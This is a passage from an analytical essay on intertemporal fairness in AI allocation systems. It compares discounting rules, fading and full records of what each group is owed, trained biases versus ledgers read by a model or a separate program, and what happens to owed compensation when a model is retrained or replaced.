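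Pitis proves that this is a general difficulty. The theorem asks for combined preferences that obey the usual axioms of expected utility, are indifferent between two plans whenever every group is, and rank tomorrow's options today as they will tomorrow. Every group's preferences must also matter, and the method must work for any set of preferences. The first two conditions force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the groups' values. If w_1 and w_2 are the weights, γ_1 and γ_2 the groups' discount factors and γ the combined one, consistency over time then requires

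w_1 · γ_1 = w_1 · γ and w_2 · γ_2 = w_2 · γ.

Since neither weight is zero, a system without a memory can meet all the conditions only if both groups have the same discount factor.

The remedy is to multiply each group's weight by its own discount factor after every round, which requires storing only one number per group. After North's first project, the weights are 0.5 for North and 0.9 for South. Choosing North's project again is then worth 2.68 and switching to South's is worth 2.70, so the system switches as planned.

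However, North's weight relative to South's falls by four ninths every round whether or not North has received anything, so this memory does not track what each group is owed. After ten rounds, North's weight is below 0.3 per cent of South's. North's impatience wins it the first round but leaves it with almost no influence later. Pitis regards this lasting control by the first round's preferences as a defect, and suggests resetting the weights every N rounds or letting old preferences fade gradually.

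An operator can avoid the problem by discounting both districts' benefits only for the shared stopping risk. Everyone's discount factor is then 1 − p, so a weighted sum with fixed weights is consistent. Pitis raises the possibility of an objective time preference of this sort but leaves open whether one exists. Using only the stopping risk would ignore how much North's residents dislike waiting, which is easier to defend for public services than for an assistant that people use by choice.

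### Who should bear the risk

Discounting for the risk of stopping may seem unfair to South when the operator creates that risk. At p = 0.1, a project for South three rounds from now counts for 7.29. If the operator becomes careless about keeping the system running and p rises to 0.4, the same project counts for 2.16. The operator thus seems able to reduce South's future claims by being unreliable, though a lender would not accept that a borrower owes less because they are likely to default.

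The reply is that the discount applies to the value of the promise, not to South's claim. South is worse off with a promise that the operator will probably not be around to keep, and a calculation that ignored this would make waiting look better than it is. Used properly, the discount increases what the operator owes South for waiting. At p = 0.4, a debt of 4 grows to 6.67 after one round, which a single win can't clear, so the system should choose the compromise instead of asking South to wait. The objection succeeds against an operator that multiplies the debt in the ledger by 1 − p instead of dividing by it.

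But the reply leaves open who should bear the burden of this risk. Interest on the debt owed to South comes out of rounds that North would otherwise have won, and North did not create the risk either. The operator could bear the burden itself by promising to make up any outstanding debt when the system stops. South would then receive its guaranteed total whether or not the system stopped early, so no interest would be necessary. Under alternation at p = 0.1, the debt could be 4 after the first round or 2 after the third, and the operator would have to make up only 0.56 on average over the system's whole life. This works only if the operator can give South something it values as much as the missing project.

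Such a payment would also make stopping more expensive. That is useful against an operator that abandons its debts, but harmful if it discourages one from shutting down an unsafe system. Buying insurance in advance would avoid discouraging shutdown, since the operator would have paid the premium whether or not it stopped the system. It would also remove the operator's financial reason to keep the system running until South had its turn.

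## Giving old losses less weight

Interest increases a debt because a later payment may never arrive. Past-discounting reduces the debt by giving older gains and losses less weight in the ledger than recent ones. Suppose the system owes South 4 and then chooses only compromises. With a 10 per cent risk of being stopped each round, interest raises the debt to 6.10 after four rounds. If the ledger instead drops 10 per cent of its balance each round, the debt falls to 2.62. If an operator applied both rules, the debt would stay at 4 and South would get nothing for the risk it bears while it waits.

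Unlike a future payment, a recorded loss has already happened, so reducing its weight needs a different justification.

### How a fading record works

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, justify it mainly by what a learning system can handle. They update each party's record after every round by

Z_t = γ · Z_(t−1) + u_t,

where u_t is what the party received in round t. (The factor γ, between 0 and 1, applies here to past rounds, not future ones as in the promised-utility framework.) With γ = 1 the record is a plain running total, and with γ = 0 it covers only the present round. A utility from k rounds ago has a weight of γ^k, so if no round brings more than u_max, the record can never exceed

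u_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max / (1 − γ).

A plain total has no such limit, since it can grow by u_max every round. The weight of a loss halves every ln(1/2) / ln γ rounds, which is its half-life.

| γ | Half-life in rounds | Largest possible record if u_max = 1 | Share of total weight on the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 40% |
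| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 1% |

Some computing clusters already share out processor time this way. The manual for the scheduling program Slurm defines a user's fair-share factor as the difference between the share of the machine they were promised and the amount they have used, which is close to a ledger in the sense used here. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* explains that past use loses weight by a constant factor each period. In *Multifactor priority configuration*, the cluster administrator Bennett (2020) gives the default half-life as seven days. Bennett would rather base it on the longest job that users may run, and says longer half-lives are ultimately "fairer". With a half-life of one day, an idle user's recorded use falls by 96.9 per cent in five days, according to SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025). Fading therefore helps whoever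 used the machine heavily last week, just as it would help North after a run of wins.

### Full memory in a learning system

A system that learns by trial and error needs some record of the past in its input to identify who is behind. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, prove that a finite memory can be enough only if the measure of how well each party has fared takes finitely many values, which rules out a running total that can grow forever. They add that in practice a system may not run long enough for this to matter.

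Kumar and Yeoh tested when it does. In their simulation, two indivisible resources arrive at each step, and the system picks two of ten agents to receive them. Most agents value a resource at a random amount between 0 and 1, but two advantaged agents always value it at 0.8 or more, so a system that maximized only total utility would keep choosing those two. The reward puts a weight of 0.1 on the current step's utility and 0.9 on the change in a fairness score calculated from the agents' records. The score is either the smallest record (egalitarian welfare) or the logarithm of the product of all the records (log Nash welfare).

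Kumar and Yeoh trained the system with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, for a million steps in each configuration, and repeated every configuration ten times. Episodes lasted 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. To compare results, they measured inequality in the agents' true totals, without discounting.

Full memory worked well up to about 500 steps but then deteriorated, and at 10,000 steps the outcome was no fairer than with no memory. Systems with fading records continued to learn fair policies. With γ = 0.999, the results were similar to those of full memory up to about 1,000 steps, then improved as the full-memory results got worse. The best γ depended on the fairness score. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but egalitarian welfare needed 0.99 because that score changes only when the worst-off agent's record does, which gives the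 system less feedback.

None of this implies that old debts are void. The experiment's measure of inequality counts every loss in full, however old, and the fading record was useful because it led to more equal totals by that measure. It could do so because the same two agents had the advantage at every step, and new resources kept arriving with which to correct any imbalance. Let D_t be the gap between two parties' fading records after round t. The gap between their true totals after T rounds is then

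D_T + (1 − γ) · (D_1 + … + D_(T−1)).

If the recorded gap keeps switching sides and averages zero, the true gap stays small. If it averages 5 at γ = 0.9, the true gap grows by about 0.5 per round. The experiment therefore shows that a short memory can prevent debts from building up, but it does not test cases where compensation must be delayed for a long time.

### Other ways to make the record learnable

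The failure of full memory seems to have more than one cause. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000, so the system had few chances to learn how to handle very large totals. Kumar and Yeoh observe that some of the poorly performing runs seemed to be catching up when training ended. The choice of record also changed the reward. Under Nash welfare, giving one unit to an agent with a total of 1,000 raises the logarithmic score by about 0.001, but if the record never exceeds 10, the same unit raises it by roughly 0.1 or more. Smaller rewards can't explain the failure under egalitarian welfare, where a unit for the worst-off agent can count as much late in an episode as early on. The ever-growing input is the more likely cause there.

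Rescaling the input is unlikely to help, because Kumar and Yeoh had already scaled it to roughly the range they expected. If that range runs to 10,000, one more unit changes the scaled input by only 0.0001. They also tried average utility per step instead of the total, but full memory failed again over long episodes. A late decision barely changes an average over thousands of steps, so it adds almost no fairness reward.

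Recording only the differences between parties' totals is more promising. If North and South alternate for 10,000 rounds, each has a total of 50,000, but the gap between them is never more than 10. Alamdari and colleagues tested records that keep only each party's lead over the worst-off. Their most successful method in a simulated lending task used such a record, but it also trained on hypothetical experiences, calculated as if the record had started from a different value, so recording differences may not fully explain its success. Their episodes lasted at most 100 steps, too short to reproduce Kumar and Yeoh's problem. Differences stay small only if the system is already fairly even-handed. If a system favoured North throughout its early training, the gap would grow as fast as North's total.

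There is stronger evidence that a full record need not prevent learning. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study a learner that must maximise its reward while keeping the long-run average of another quantity, g, at or above zero. If g is a group's utility minus its guarantee, the running total

z_(t+1) = z_t − g_t

is the group's debt when positive and its surplus when negative. Apart from rounding, the learner keeps this total without any discounting. Its reward in each round falls by the increase in a penalty Φ(z), or rises by the decrease. The penalty is zero for a surplus, grows with the square of a small debt and grows in a straight line for a larger one. The line has a fixed slope, so a single round can change the reward by only a limited amount, however large the debt already is. Added up over all rounds, the changes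 cancel except for the penalty on the final debt.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the final debt and the reward lost through learning grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm's computing time grows with the horizon, on the order of T^(5/2), but the algorithm doesn't have to learn how the record changes, because that is simple arithmetic. Alamdari and colleagues' hypothetical experiences rely on the same fact. The proof covers one guarantee in a problem with a small, finite number of situations, and it assumes that some policy can exceed the guarantee by a known margin. A neural network trained with PPO has no comparable assurance. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that learning over long horizons requires old losses to fade.

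### What a fading record hides

Suppose a group loses 1 in every round and γ is 0.9. Its recorded debt approaches 10 but never exceeds it, because near 10 the amount that fades each round roughly equals the new loss. After 100 rounds the group has lost 100. A single payment of 10 from the operator would then clear the recorded debt, although the group would still be 90 short.

A recorded debt of nearly 10 could also come from one recent loss of 10, so the fading record doesn't show whether a group had one bad round or has lost for as long as the system has run. Debt caps can fail for the same reason. If the operator has promised to intervene when a debt reaches 12, a group whose recorded debt levels off just below 10 will never qualify. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this, because the recorded debt then passes 12 in round 13, but a high enough cap would bring the problem back.

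Fading also gives the operator a reason to delay compensation. At γ = 0.9, a debt of 4 owed to South falls below 2 after seven rounds of compromises, even if South has received nothing towards it.

### Groups that join late

Kumar and Yeoh offer another argument for fading. If one person has been the only participant for ten rounds and a second joins in round 11, full memory gives the newcomer priority until the two totals are equal. Kumar and Yeoh suggest this could be unfair to the first person, who took nothing from anyone.

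Suppose North is the city's only district for ten rounds and wins its project each time, and South joins in round 11. From then on, the system chooses between the two districts' projects, favouring the district with the lower record. With full memory, South wins the next ten rounds. At γ = 0.9, North's record has fallen to 65 by the time South joins, and South wins only five rounds before North wins again.

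But the same would happen if South had been there from the start and lost all ten rounds. Its record would again be zero, and fading would again cut ten rounds of compensation to five. An entry date can distinguish a newcomer from a neglected group, which a discount factor cannot. If South's guarantee of 4 per round starts in round 11, the debt owed to it after round t is 4(t − 10) minus what it has received, so it joins with no debt owed to it and no special priority. A district that was present all along keeps its full claim.

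Perpetual voting rules assume a fixed set of voters, so they also need an entry rule. Under Perpetual PAV, a newcomer who starts with the standard weight of 1 would count as much as six residents who have each won five times. Under Perpetual Consensus, the same starting weight is exactly average. An operator that just adds new voters to the list would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, what past claims they have.

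Whether a newcomer should catch up depends on whether it had a claim to the earlier benefits. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) considers participants who have contributed equally to a shared computing system but start using it at different times. The system cannot take back resources it has given out, so it reserves an equal share for each participant still to come. One of the paper's rules allows a newcomer to prefer an earlier arrival's share to its own only if the earlier arrival has received nothing since the newcomer came. In an example with three participants, the first two each hold 4/9 of the resource they need most when the third arrives. The third gets 1/3 of the resource it needs most, which is an equal share, and the other two get nothing more.

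Applied by analogy to the districts' running totals, this rule would stop North from winning until South caught up, which would take ten rounds. That seems right if South's residents had been paying into the city's budget all along, but not if builders finished the district only in round 11. If South already existed but the operator had left it out of the ledger, its entry date should be the day the system began deciding for it.

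### Claims that expire

Legal systems also let old claims lapse, usually because evidence deteriorates and people need to know when they can no longer be sued. In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. The claim keeps its full value until the deadline. If the defendant has deliberately concealed relevant facts, the period starts only when the claimant discovers the concealment or could reasonably have discovered it. A part payment or signed written acknowledgement of a debt restarts the period.

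A fading record lacks these protections. It starts reducing South's claim in the first round, even if nobody has told South about the loss. A creditor can also stop the time limit from running by suing, but South can do nothing similar if the operator alone decides when to repay. An expiry rule closer to the law would keep each loss at full value for a fixed number of rounds, not counting those in which the system had no way to reduce the debt.

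It would also have to date each loss separately. GSI's *Multifactor Priorities*, a set of notes on Slurm, lists a setting that clears everyone's recorded consumption at regular intervals, as an alternative to gradual fading. In a city, such a reset would erase yesterday's loss along with older ones, so South would get no compensation for a loss just before the reset. Alamdari and colleagues also tried a record that returns to zero only when all parties have equal totals. This keeps the numbers small without cancelling anyone's claim, provided the totals do become equal from time to time.

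### When forgetting is justified

The best reason to reduce an old claim is that the people who bore the loss have left. If 5 per cent of South's residents leave each year and are replaced, about half of those who lost a decision will be gone after 13.5 years. A discount factor of 0.95 per year would then reflect the share of residents who stay, just as 1 − p reflects the system's chance of survival. If North has the same turnover, many of the residents who give up a project to repay South will never have benefited from the original decision.

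This argument fails when the loss continues. If a district missed out on a library, its new residents still go without one after every original resident has moved away. The ledger should then record a new loss every year instead of gradually giving the original one less weight.

Kumar and Yeoh also cite psychological research in which people became more willing to forgive as time passed. This finding may help predict which policies the public will accept, but it does not show that the debt has shrunk, and it is normally up to the injured party to forgive. If South's residents agreed to write off losses after ten years in exchange for a higher guarantee now, their consent would justify the rule better than a general human tendency to forgive.

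A large old debt could also dominate decisions for years, as when North must lose ten rounds in a row. The operator can address this by spreading the compensation over more rounds. If South wins two rounds out of every three, a gap of 100 closes after 30 rounds, and North still wins ten of them. Because this takes longer than ten consecutive wins, the system is more likely to stop before South is fully compensated, but the operator doesn't cancel any of the debt.

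An operator that needs a fading record for training can also keep the plain total, which means storing one extra number per group. Kumar and Yeoh did much the same when they trained on fading records and judged the results by plain totals. If a group loses 1 in every round, an auditor would see a debt of 100 after 100 rounds, along with the fading record of 10 that the system uses to make decisions.

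## Compensation learned in the weights and compensation kept in a record

An auditor can read a plain total, but South gets its library only if something turns that total into a different decision. Developers could also do without a record and train the model itself to make up for past losses. There are three basic designs:

- With a trained tilt, developers train the model on data that favour South because it has lost before, for instance by giving its residents' comparisons extra weight. The tilt becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the system keeps no ledger.
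- A ledger-reading model receives the ledger as part of its input, alongside the options, and learns during training how to respond to it.
- With a separate program, the model only estimates how much each group would gain from each option. Ordinary software then adjusts those estimates according to the ledger and makes the decision.

### A tilt with no stopping point

Suppose North's project wins the first round, which leaves a debt of 4 to South. The operator then trains the model to prefer South's project, and the model chooses it in every later round.

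| Round | Winner | North's total | South's total | Guaranteed to each | Debt to South | Debt to North |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | South | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | South | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | South | 10 | 30 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | South | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The tilt clears the debt to South in one round, then creates a debt to North that grows by 4 every round. The weights don't change when South wins, so the model behaves the same way whether the debt to South is 4, 40 or zero.

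A milder tilt only slows this down. If the model picks South's project 70 per cent of the time and North's otherwise, South gets 7 per round on average, and the debt of 4 is gone within two rounds. North gets 3, which is 1 less than its guarantee, so its surplus of 6 from the first round lasts six more rounds. At 60 per cent, North averages 4, which meets its guarantee, but South still averages 2 more than North per round, or 200 more over 100 rounds.

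The operator could retrain the model once South has caught up. But it would need a ledger to tell when that was.

### Why the present situation is not enough

A trained tilt is one case of a more general problem. A policy is Markovian if it chooses based only on the present situation, not on how that situation came about. In the two-district example, every round offers the same three options, so a Markovian policy that involves no chance must make the same choice every time. Only the compromise, chosen every round, gives both districts their guaranteed 4.

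Randomizing the choice helps only on average. Suppose the policy picks South's project with probability q and North's otherwise. If North won the last round, the policy fails to compensate South with probability 1 − q. If South won, it fails to compensate North with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The memoryless rule in Zahedi and Freeman's example had the same weakness.

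An exception arises when the present situation contains traces of the past. If the model's input includes a map of the city's libraries, the map shows which district went without one and so serves as a partial record.

Alamdari and colleagues introduced the general framework for this problem at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call fairness non-Markovian when judging it requires the history of decisions. In one of their examples, two plans each deliver 40,000 vaccine doses to country A and 40,000 to country B over four months. One plan supplies A for two months and then B for two months, while the other sends each country 10,000 doses a month. The totals are the same, but B waits two months for any protection under the first plan.

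For some definitions of fairness, even running totals contain too little information. One of the paper's measures adds up the gaps between a party's total and the average after each round. If the districts win in the order North, South, North, South, South's gaps are −5, 0, −5 and 0, for a sum of −10. In the order North, South, South, North, they are −5, 0, 5 and 0, for a sum of zero. The totals are equal after two rounds, so a system trying to balance this measure would also have to remember which district won first.

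### Teaching a model to use a ledger

Alamdari and colleagues solve the problem by adding a memory to the situation that the model sees. The memory starts at a fixed value and changes after each decision according to a known rule:

new memory = μ(old memory, action, new situation).

In the two-district example, the memory could be North's lead over South. The rule μ adds 10 to this lead when North's project wins, subtracts 10 when South's wins and leaves the lead unchanged after a compromise. A policy that sees the options and the lead can be Markovian in the enlarged situation and still compensate South. If the record is a total that can grow without limit, the policy's input can too, which is one reason Kumar and Yeoh prefer a fading record.

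The model must still learn what to do at each value of the memory, including values it has rarely encountered. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. After every real decision, FairQCM also calculates what would have happened if the memory had started at other values. If North led by 10 and choosing South's project cut that lead to 0, the algorithm can work out that the same choice would have cut a lead of 20 to 10 and turned a lead of 0 into a deficit of 10. It calculates the reward for each case and learns from all of them.

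This works because the memory doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions for Q-learning, the basic version of FairQCM converges to the best policy. The algorithm must choose the hypothetical memories before it receives the result of the action. Otherwise it could add more examples after lucky outcomes and overestimate how common those outcomes are.

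They tested a neural-network version in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The system chooses who gets the doughnut and wastes it if that customer is absent. Its reward after each successful delivery is the sum of log(doughnuts received so far + 1) over all customers, so it gains more by serving customers who have had few. In the second, a bank chooses among four loan applicants for 40 steps. Two belong to a group with an initial repayment probability of 0.5, and two to a group with an initial repayment probability of 0.9. The system loses reward in proportion to the difference between the groups' loan counts, and it must also earn a 10 per cent profit margin.

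The researchers compared FairQCM with systems that had a designed record but no hypothetical experiences, and with a recurrent neural network, which builds its own internal summary of past steps. FairQCM was the fairest in both simulations, and every system in the lending test met the profit target. The recurrent network did better than some of the systems with a designed record.

The comparison was not entirely equal because, in the doughnut test, FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences, while the systems with designed records used batches of 64. Some of FairQCM's advantage may come from the extra computation, although the method is also meant to make additional experience easy to obtain.

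*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) extended learned compensation to several agents that compete for resources. Each agent estimates the value of its possible actions, and a central program selects the combination with the highest total value that the available resources allow. The agents' inputs include how far ahead or behind each one is, so the compensation depends on a record the models read rather than on a fixed bias trained into their weights. The training reward gives utility a weight of 1 − β and reductions in the variance of the agents' totals a weight of β.

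One of their tests has four agents and a single job. The agent holding the job earns 1 per step. Before another agent can take the job, the holder must spend a step giving it up and earns nothing in that step. Over 100 steps, one agent could earn 100 by keeping the job throughout. Constant handovers yield only 50 in total, while a few well-spaced ones yield 96, or 24 for each agent.

| Method | Total utility | Worst-off agent's utility | Variance |
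|---|---|---|---|
| One combined estimate of utility and fairness | 96.28 | 21.79 | 4.44 |
| Separate estimates of utility and fairness | 95.81 | 22.21 | 2.54 |
| Fairness estimate added to a fixed utility model | 96.00 | 22.71 | 1.48 |
| FEN, an earlier method | 99.89 | 0 | 1,839.76 |
| SOTO, an earlier method (its fairest version here) | 90.92 | 10.62 | 421.93 |

All three new methods came close to the best solution. Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt the two earlier methods, which assume that agents act independently, so those methods would probably do better in their usual setting than the table shows.

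The choice between one estimate and two matters more after training, because an operator with a combined estimate must train a new model to change the balance between utility and fairness. With separate estimates, the operator can change that balance by adjusting β while the system is running, and can see how much each estimate contributed to a decision.

### Keeping the adjustment outside the model

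A separate program can handle compensation without changing the model. Alamdari and colleagues mention that COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, used an allocation algorithm whose inputs included the programme's past allocations. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) similarly includes past unfairness in the optimisation problem the system solves at each step.

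Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, designed such a program for models that already estimate the value of each action. It needs no further training. Leaving out one correction term, its score for an option is

(1 − β) · estimated utility + β · estimated gain in fairness.

Suppose β is 0.1 and fairness is the negative of the variance of the two districts' totals. If the totals are 10 and 0, another win for North raises the variance from 25 to 100, so fairness falls by 75. A win for South lowers the variance to zero, so fairness rises by 25.

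| Totals so far (North, South) | Score of North's project | Score of South's project | Score of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| 10, 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The program strongly favours South while South is behind and treats the districts alike once their totals are equal, so no one has to switch the compensation off.

To score the compromise, the program uses a shortcut: it calculates the effect of each party's gain separately and adds the results, which avoids checking every combination of actions. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for variance and three other measures, this sum never overstates the true gain in fairness, provided that the utility estimates are accurate and nobody's total falls. However, the sum can understate the gain. When the districts' totals are 10 and 10, a compromise leaves them exactly equal and should win with its true score of 7.2, but it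 narrowly loses when the program uses the shortcut.

In a simulation of shared taxi rides in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles, the program reduced inequality between passengers from different neighbourhoods and between drivers. A variant of an earlier method gave bonuses to those who were behind but did not penalise those who were ahead, and it eventually made drivers' trip numbers more unequal than doing nothing would have. Even a correct record can therefore lead to worse decisions if the formula that uses it is poor.

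### A record that changes nothing

If β is zero, the program will make the same decisions as a system with no ledger, even if it keeps updating its ledger and reports a debt of 400 to South.

Raising β is not always enough either. Kumar and Yeoh tried their program on the task with four agents and one job, using fairness measures that improve whenever anyone's total rises. Without the correction term, the agent that had the job never gave it up, even at β = 1, when the program optimized only for fairness. The record of past earnings was accurate throughout, but the program assessed each agent separately, and keeping the job was always the only choice that brought its holder a gain.

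The correction term compares the gain in fairness from giving the job to its current holder with the average gain from giving it to someone else. With this term, the program came close to the best solution, although Kumar and Yeoh had to search for suitable values of β and the correction's strength.

### Language models and their own history

A language model can read a ledger in its prompt without special training, but it may not act on it. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested how eight models from 2024 responded to a simpler record, their own earlier answers. The models received each question 30 times, either in separate conversations or all in one conversation.

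GPT-4o chose 7 about 70 per cent of the time when asked for a random digit in separate conversations. When it could see its previous answers, it chose each digit about equally often. Across all eight models, seeing earlier answers reduced the share of the most common answer by an average of 41 percentage points for random choices, but only 27 points for questions about preferences. When asked how it would vote in a simulated 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o kept choosing Joe Biden even though it could see that it had chosen him every time. Seeing earlier answers corrected an imbalance mainly when the request called for balance. By analogy, an operator should show the model the numbers in the ledger and tell it what the ledger is for.

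The closest test of repeated allocation is *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 language models assigned tasks to 12 recipients of different ability over about 100 rounds. Each task counted as a benefit to whoever received it. The score multiplies equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality) by the return on the cost of the work.

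| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Every model scored lower than the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest, with ties going to the recipient with the highest return. Every model also distributed tasks less equally than random choice did. However, the models kept only the three most recent turns of history. The paper defines that history as including an overall inequality score but not a count for each recipient. If the models had no other access to the counts, the result is better evidence of the value of a tally than of how models use one.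 The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A short window of past decisions can hide a debt. If the system chooses three compromises after North's first win, a model given only the last three rounds has no information showing that South is owed anything. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) notes more generally that the designer must set the maximum length of the history in advance, and that fairness over a long period does not guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it, or the reverse.

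Reacting to the last decision is also different from keeping a balance across decisions. In the simulation in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), five models moved resources between parts of a company, and the weaker models repeatedly alternated between funding a unit generously and cutting its funds. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found that social bias in conversations often disappeared and later returned, so a fair answer in one turn is not evidence of a lasting correction. Neither experiment asked a model to compensate a group for an earlier loss.

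### Checking, correcting and protecting the system

Compensation can look like bias. Choosing South's project in the second round seems arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know about the first, and *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* notes that taking past unfairness into account can produce decisions that seem unfair when viewed in isolation. If a separate program calculates the scores, an auditor can recalculate them and see that South won because it was behind. If the model reads the ledger itself, the auditor can give it the same options with different ledgers and check whether its decision changes.

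When a model has been trained to favour South, an auditor can measure only how often it does so. Distinguishing a 60–40 tilt from an even split takes roughly 200 test decisions, and the result still doesn't show whether the tilt compensates for a loss or is a prejudice.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in a ledger. If builders cancel North's library after the first round, the operator changes North's total from 10 to 0, and the ledger then shows a debt of 4 to each district. A trained tilt would keep favouring South until the operator retrained the model, and nobody could say exactly how much of the tilt came from the mistaken entry.

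The same openness makes a ledger easy to falsify. Changing South's total from 0 to 10 would cancel its claim. The operator could guard against this by keeping every past entry and giving copies to people outside its control. It would also have to protect the program's settings, since reducing β to zero has the same effect as erasing the debts. A trained tilt is harder to edit precisely, but someone could introduce one through the training data without leaving an entry for an auditor to find.

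A language model that reads a ledger has another weak point, because other text in the prompt may affect how it responds. When Shi and colleagues added promises of reward or threats of punishment to the instructions, the equality of allocations rose by 0.08 on average, but other wording could presumably lower it. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanation to one sentence lowered equality from 0.59 to 0.45. Prompt wording can't influence a counter in a separate program in this way.

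Privacy depends more on how detailed the information is than on whether it is kept in a record or in the weights. Two district totals reveal little about any resident, but a perpetual voting ledger that records which decisions satisfied each person could reveal their political views. The variance-based reward in *DECAF* requires each agent to have only its own total and the average. Removing the record does not remove the risk, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. An operator can delete one person's row from a ledger, but may have to retrain the model to remove that person's influence from the weights.

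### What further training does to learned compensation

Neural networks often lose earlier behaviour when they train on new data that does not reinforce it, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A simplified calculation shows how this could affect compensation. Let b be the strength of the tilt, so that the model chooses South's project with probability 1/(1 + e^(−b)). A value of b = 0.405 gives 60 per cent. Suppose the new data alone would lead to b_new, and a penalty of strength λ keeps the model close to its old value, b_old. If training minimises

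(b − b_new)² + λ · (b − b_old)²,

the result is

b = (b_new + λ · b_old) / (1 + λ).

If the new data favour neither district, b_new is zero. With no penalty, the tilt disappears, while with λ = 1, half of it remains and the model chooses South's project 55 per cent of the time. With a very large λ, almost all of it remains. RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep a model close to its reference version. In a real network, training on one subject can also change behaviour on another, so the outcome is harder to predict.

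None of these quantities depends on what South is owed. If the tilt fades before South has caught up, South gets less than it is owed, and if the tilt lasts beyond that point, North gives up too much. Making learned values more durable would therefore prevent only the first of these errors.

A ledger-reading model has a different weakness. Its ledger survives training because it is stored elsewhere, but training can change how the model responds to it. If the new training data contain only decisions in which nobody is owed anything, the model may learn to ignore the ledger. The operator can check for this by repeating the test with different ledgers after each round of training.

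A separate program can keep the same formula after the model is retrained, provided that the model still reports utilities on the same scale. But the program can work less well if the model's estimates become less accurate. Kumar and Yeoh observed a related problem when they added a fairness estimate to a fixed utility model. With a large β, the system seemed to reach situations that were rare in the utility model's training, where its estimates were probably worse.

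### Losses that nobody recorded

The best argument for learned compensation is that a ledger covers only the losses someone has entered. Suppose planners have often given priority to districts with old drains, few buses and long waits for repairs. A model trained on their decisions might learn to give priority to any district with these problems, even one that has no entry in the ledger. It might also recognise combinations of small disadvantages that no one thought to measure.

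Alamdari and colleagues' experiments offer limited support for learned compensation. Their recurrent network learned to use the past without a designed record, and they consider such networks a reasonable option where a record is difficult to design. But the network's input included all the relevant events, so the experiments did not test whether it could detect a loss that the input left out.

A model that responds to signs of neglect also responds to need, which is not the same as debt. If South gets new drains, the sign disappears and the preference may end at the right time. But if South accepts a park instead of a library, the library is still missing, so the model may keep favouring South after the operator has fully compensated it. A loss that leaves no visible trace, such as a cancelled festival, brings no compensation. A district may also have old drains because its residents voted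 to spend the money on something else.

An operator could use the model to look for possible omissions from the ledger without using it to set the amount owed. If the model repeatedly rated South as neglected while the ledger showed no debt, someone could investigate and, if the loss was real, record it in the ledger with a date and an amount. Later decisions would reduce that amount, and the extra priority would end when it reached zero.

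## What happens to the debt when the model is retrained, replaced or retired

A debt can still be outstanding when the operator changes the model that was going to settle it. Suppose a city has four districts. North is well ahead of its guarantee, and the city owes South 12, East 6 and West 2. These three districts can collect only if their balances are kept through the change and a system still acts on them afterwards.

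### Four kinds of change

Further training of the same model leaves the ledger intact but can weaken the model's response to it or gradually remove a learned tilt. This change is the easiest to overlook because the model keeps its name and the surrounding software still runs. If nobody checks, South may stop receiving repayments while the ledger still shows 12, though an auditor could at least discover this later.

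A new version from the same supplier has new weights, so it lacks whatever the old version learned from the operator's own training unless the operator repeats that training. The operator's written instructions carry over, but they were drafted and tested for the old version. The balances survive if they are in the operator's database, but not if they existed only in the old version's conversation history.

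The operator can also lose the evidence for the debt when it changes supplier. The former supplier may hold the decision logs and the only working copy of the old model, and the operator may lose access to both when the contract ends. The ledger might still show 12 for South, but the operator could not recalculate the figure or test whether the new model responds to it as the old one did.

If the operator retires the model without a successor, even a perfect record of the debt won't help South, because no decisions remain in which to compensate it. The operator therefore has to start settling the debts while the model is still running.

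### What better successors get wrong

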